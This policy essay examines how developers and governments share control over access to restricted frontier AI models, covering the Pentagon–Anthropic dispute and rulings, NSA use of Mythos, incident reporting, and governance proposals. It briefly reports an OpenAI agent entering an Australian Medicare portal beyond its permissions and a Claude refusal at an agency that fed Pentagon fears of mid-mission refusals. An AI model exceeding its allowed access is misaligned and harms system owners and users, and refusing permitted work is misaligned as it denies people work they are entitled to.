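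## How power over access is divided between developers and governments

An organisation that wants to use a restricted model needs a developer willing to provide it and a government willing to allow it. Either can refuse, but they hold different powers.

| Holder | Power | What it allows | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | First knowledge of a capability | Choosing whom to tell, and when | Rivals may soon find the same capability |
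| Developer | Staff and computers | Running, repairing and improving the model | The work needs chips, electricity and often foreign engineers |
| Developer | Terms of use | Forbidding uses that the law permits | A contract does not physically stop anyone |
| Developer | The off switch | Ending access within hours | It works only where the developer controls the service |
| Government | Licences | Delaying or blocking exports | Export law fits hosted models badly |
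| Government | Procurement | Choosing suppliers and excluding others | Officials cannot normally make a company sell |
| Government | Secrecy law | Hiding tests and reasons from attackers | The public cannot check whether a decision was fair |
| Government | Intelligence | Watching what foreign attackers do | It may not reveal what an unreleased model can do |
| Government | Prosecution | Punishing misuse and disobedience | It usually comes after the harm |

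When a model discovers something that affects everyone, it matters a great deal who learns of it first. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about the mathematics behind two American encryption standards, based on findings from an internal research model. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that 21 independent cryptographers judged the new attack far too weak to break either standard. Hours before the papers appeared, two members of Congress had asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies. If the attack had been stronger, Anthropic's researchers would have decided who heard about it first.

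Procurement has become one of the tools the government uses most actively. In December, *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, by the lawyers Howard and Lerman (2026), described restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as the latest sign that the government is relying more on its powers over supply chains. The Pentagon had used the same kind of power against Anthropic nine months earlier.

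### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and permitted some offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude was not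 reliable enough for autonomous killing.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but did not think a supplier should be able to veto lawful operations. The Pentagon also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

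On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology.

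Hegseth announced the designation that day, and the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic in early March. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

Neither side got what it most wanted, because neither could force the other to accept its terms. Anthropic could refuse to sign the clause, and the Pentagon could respond by cancelling its contracts. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but it is not known to have done so. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

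Anthropic also could not enforce the two limits it was defending. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that it cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its model and has no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The government version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. It has much more control over customers of its hosted models.

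### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged it in two courts.

The California case concerned a law about the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. On 27 August the judge ruled that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even for non-military work. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

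The second law covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two to one. The majority relied on the law's broader wording and did not reject the California ruling, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required a hostile motive.

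The majority found the Pentagon's fears reasonable partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem, so the incident is weak evidence about the version built for national security work. The majority also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms, although Amodei had stated publicly that the company never objected to particular military operations. The evidence about the operation matters more than the refusal, because a commander needs to know before a mission whether a supplier will object to it.

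The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate models already deployed on government systems. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough to uphold the designation that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling may let the government use a law associated with hostile suppliers against domestic companies whose terms conflict with what it wants.

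For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but contractors can use it for other work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic complains that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

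In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Claude in their own work for the Pentagon, especially for a task such as checking code.

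OpenAI's contracts make the Pentagon's position harder to understand. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company announced in July that its existing work with the Pentagon excludes mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepts limits from OpenAI much like those it refused from Anthropic. The wording may differ in ways that matter to military lawyers, or the dispute may have been as much about Anthropic's public criticism as its terms.

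### The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April despite the designation. TechRadar's *US security agency still using Mythos despite ban* attributes this to unnamed sources who spoke to Axios. Neither the NSA nor the Pentagon had commented.

A possible reason for the agency's interest emerged on 11 June. Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, had told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during an authorised test. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* stresses that the only source is Warner's account of a private briefing. Even if Warner exaggerated, an agency that had seen anything like this would want to keep using the model to find weaknesses in its own systems.

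The next day's Commerce order was aimed at foreigners, but Defense One reported that it also caused parts of the NSA to lose access to Mythos 5, even though the agency has a role in judging such models.

On 21 June Trump told Axios that he no longer considered Amodei a national security threat. But in early September the Pentagon's Emil Michael said again that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. By then, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had noted that the government was discussing working with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas.

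The government's powers are therefore divided among departments, whereas a developer can make one decision for the whole company. A developer that has an agreement with the Commerce Department can still face action from the Pentagon, and an agency that depends on a model can lose access to it because of another department's decision.

### The Medicare delay and a duty to report

In June, one of OpenAI's agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. It therefore took OpenAI between 32 and 91 days to discover the intrusion, and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

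European data protection law generally requires organisations to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning about it. A similar rule for AI incidents would have brought the warning forward by one to five weeks. In that time, the Australian government could have closed the route the agent used, checked what the agent had read and looked for the same weakness elsewhere.

The rule would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice. If the deadline runs only from discovery, a company also has a reason not to look hard. Legislators would need to require developers to keep records of what their agents do and check those records regularly. They would also have to specify who receives the report. A notice to an agency in Washington might not reach Canberra for weeks, so the developer should also have to tell whoever runs the affected system.

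The best objection to a short deadline is that early reports will often be wrong or incomplete. A developer could send a brief warning within three days and a full account a month later. Penalties would have to apply to late reports, but not to honest early ones that later proved mistaken.

A duty to report incidents would narrow the gap between what developers and governments know about harm, but not about capabilities. If a developer's internal model became able to break into banks but had not yet done so, there would be no incident to report, and governments would still need early testing to learn about it. The Senate bill on incident reporting that The Vanguard USA mentions is aimed only at large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, so it may not help an Australian health agency.

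### Do the models count as infrastructure?

Calling a service infrastructure should justify special public duties only when people depend on it, cannot quickly replace it, and suffer serious harm when it stops. There should also be a public rule about who receives it.

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a useful comparison because the US government owns it and, until May 2000, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The added errors could put a position wrong by up to about 100 metres, but military receivers could remove them. The US Coast Guard, also part of the government, partly undid this policy by broadcasting corrections so that ships could navigate safely.

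| Condition | GPS today | Restricted cyber models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Very high, in transport, telephones and the timing of electricity grids | High for some security teams, low for most essential services |
| No quick substitute | Partly met, since many receivers also use European, Russian or Chinese satellites | Not met for routine code scanning; partly met for testing whole networks |
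| Serious harm from interruption | Often immediate | Mostly slower repairs |
| Public rule for who is served | Met, since federal law requires a free civilian service worldwide | Partly met, since developers publish entry conditions but officials do not |

The nineteen-day shutdown in June is the best evidence of how much defenders depend on these models. Defenders complained loudly, but nobody has shown that a hospital or power station stopped working. Many defenders could switch to another model, and IBTimes UK reports that some American Glasswing partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

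That could change as organisations hand over daily work to models. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 security alerts a day, a model resolves 900 of them, and the bank keeps only enough analysts for the other 100. If the bank loses the model, each analyst has ten times as much work, and an intruder can go unnoticed because nobody reads the alert. The infrastructure test therefore applies to how people use a model as much as to the model itself, as it does for a water plant that cannot run without its model.

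The lack of a public rule is already a problem. Gold reported in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* that the Commerce Secretary restored access to Mythos 5 in June for "certain trusted partners". An organisation left off the list could not look up the requirements for joining. GPS users got much more warning of a change in access, because the US government announced in 1996 that it intended to stop degrading the civilian signal within ten years, and it did so after four.

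The comparison with GPS is limited because satellites broadcast to everyone at no extra cost per listener, while a model needs computing power for every request and its developer can check each customer. Congress could sensibly require a free civilian GPS signal for the whole world, but the same rule would be unwise for a model with its cyber safeguards off. A more suitable rule would require published criteria and a period of notice before access is withdrawn, except in emergencies.

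So the strongest cyber models do not yet meet the test as a group. They come closest for the few organisations whose work other models cannot do, and for any that have replaced staff with them.

### Proposals for sharing the power

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group, wants the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA in charge of its cyber security. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists what the industry would gain, including free help with incidents and current information about threats. Its main argument is that a few models now support many other sectors, so an attack on one developer could harm all those sectors.

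Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects frontier models to get some such status eventually. But he predicts that departments will fight over who leads, and he notes that the space and cloud computing industries have made similar claims. The more basic objection is that the designation would protect AI companies without giving anyone a right to use their models, so a rural hospital would be no closer to getting Mythos. The proposal deals much better with the threat of an attack on Anthropic than with the threat of another shutdown.

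Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. If a foreign state steals a model's weights, the developer loses some sales, but every organisation the state attacks with the model is also harmed. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on guarding the weights.

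On the day that article appeared, Amodei said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. The Ukrainian outlet Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that internal checks had found more than 18,000 security problems that needed attention. The announcement shows that a company can put security first without being ordered to, but also that a developer that takes security seriously still had a lot of work to do.

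A government that guards an AI laboratory may also come to control what the laboratory releases. Officials who vet the staff could exclude foreign engineers, and officials who guard the model weights could more easily decide who uses them. The government could avoid some of these risks by setting security standards and inspecting companies against them, while leaving the companies in charge of their own systems.

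Licensing by statute would deal more directly with access. Congress would define which models need a licence and give developers and excluded users a legal right to the written reasons and appeals that De Mooy proposed. Supporters can point out that none of this was in place in June.

The Pentagon case shows how little an appeal might achieve. Anthropic went to the Washington court on 9 March and got its ruling on 25 September, 200 days later, even though the court had agreed to expedite the case. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, so a defender who won an appeal that slowly might regain access to the model only after attackers had something similar. The majority also excused the Pentagon for skipping required procedures, reasoning that following them would not have changed Hegseth's decision. A useful appeal process would need a deadline of days, judges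 who could see classified evidence, and a requirement to consider whether a narrower restriction would have been enough.

Alternatively, an independent body could allocate scarce access. Anthropic's top tier has room for up to 25 organisations. A board could fill those places by scoring applicants on how many people rely on them, how well they could protect the model and how quickly they could fix the vulnerabilities it found. A large bank might score well on protection and speed, while a company that secures 200 hospitals might score higher on the number of people who rely on it. Both could see from their scores why they were accepted or rejected.

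An independent board would still depend on others for almost all its information. Developers would tell it what a model can do, and intelligence agencies would tell it who is under attack, so either could influence its decisions. The board would also struggle to make a developer serve a customer the developer distrusted. The developer's objection would be reasonable, because its own reputation and systems would suffer if the board chose badly. The board therefore seems more useful for choosing among applicants that have already passed the security checks than for deciding who passes them.

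The remaining option is to let developers decide who gets access. They know their models best and can act within hours. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April although no law required it to. A company's refusal can also protect people where the law is out of date, as Anthropic claimed to be doing over surveillance.

Developers are unelected, and they lose customers when they are more careful than their competitors. Amodei wants governments to set rules for the most capable systems, and OpenAI's statement on national security says that companies should help to inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Anthropic could not control what the Pentagon does with AI by refusing, because other companies also sell it. Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that the department had many other suppliers.
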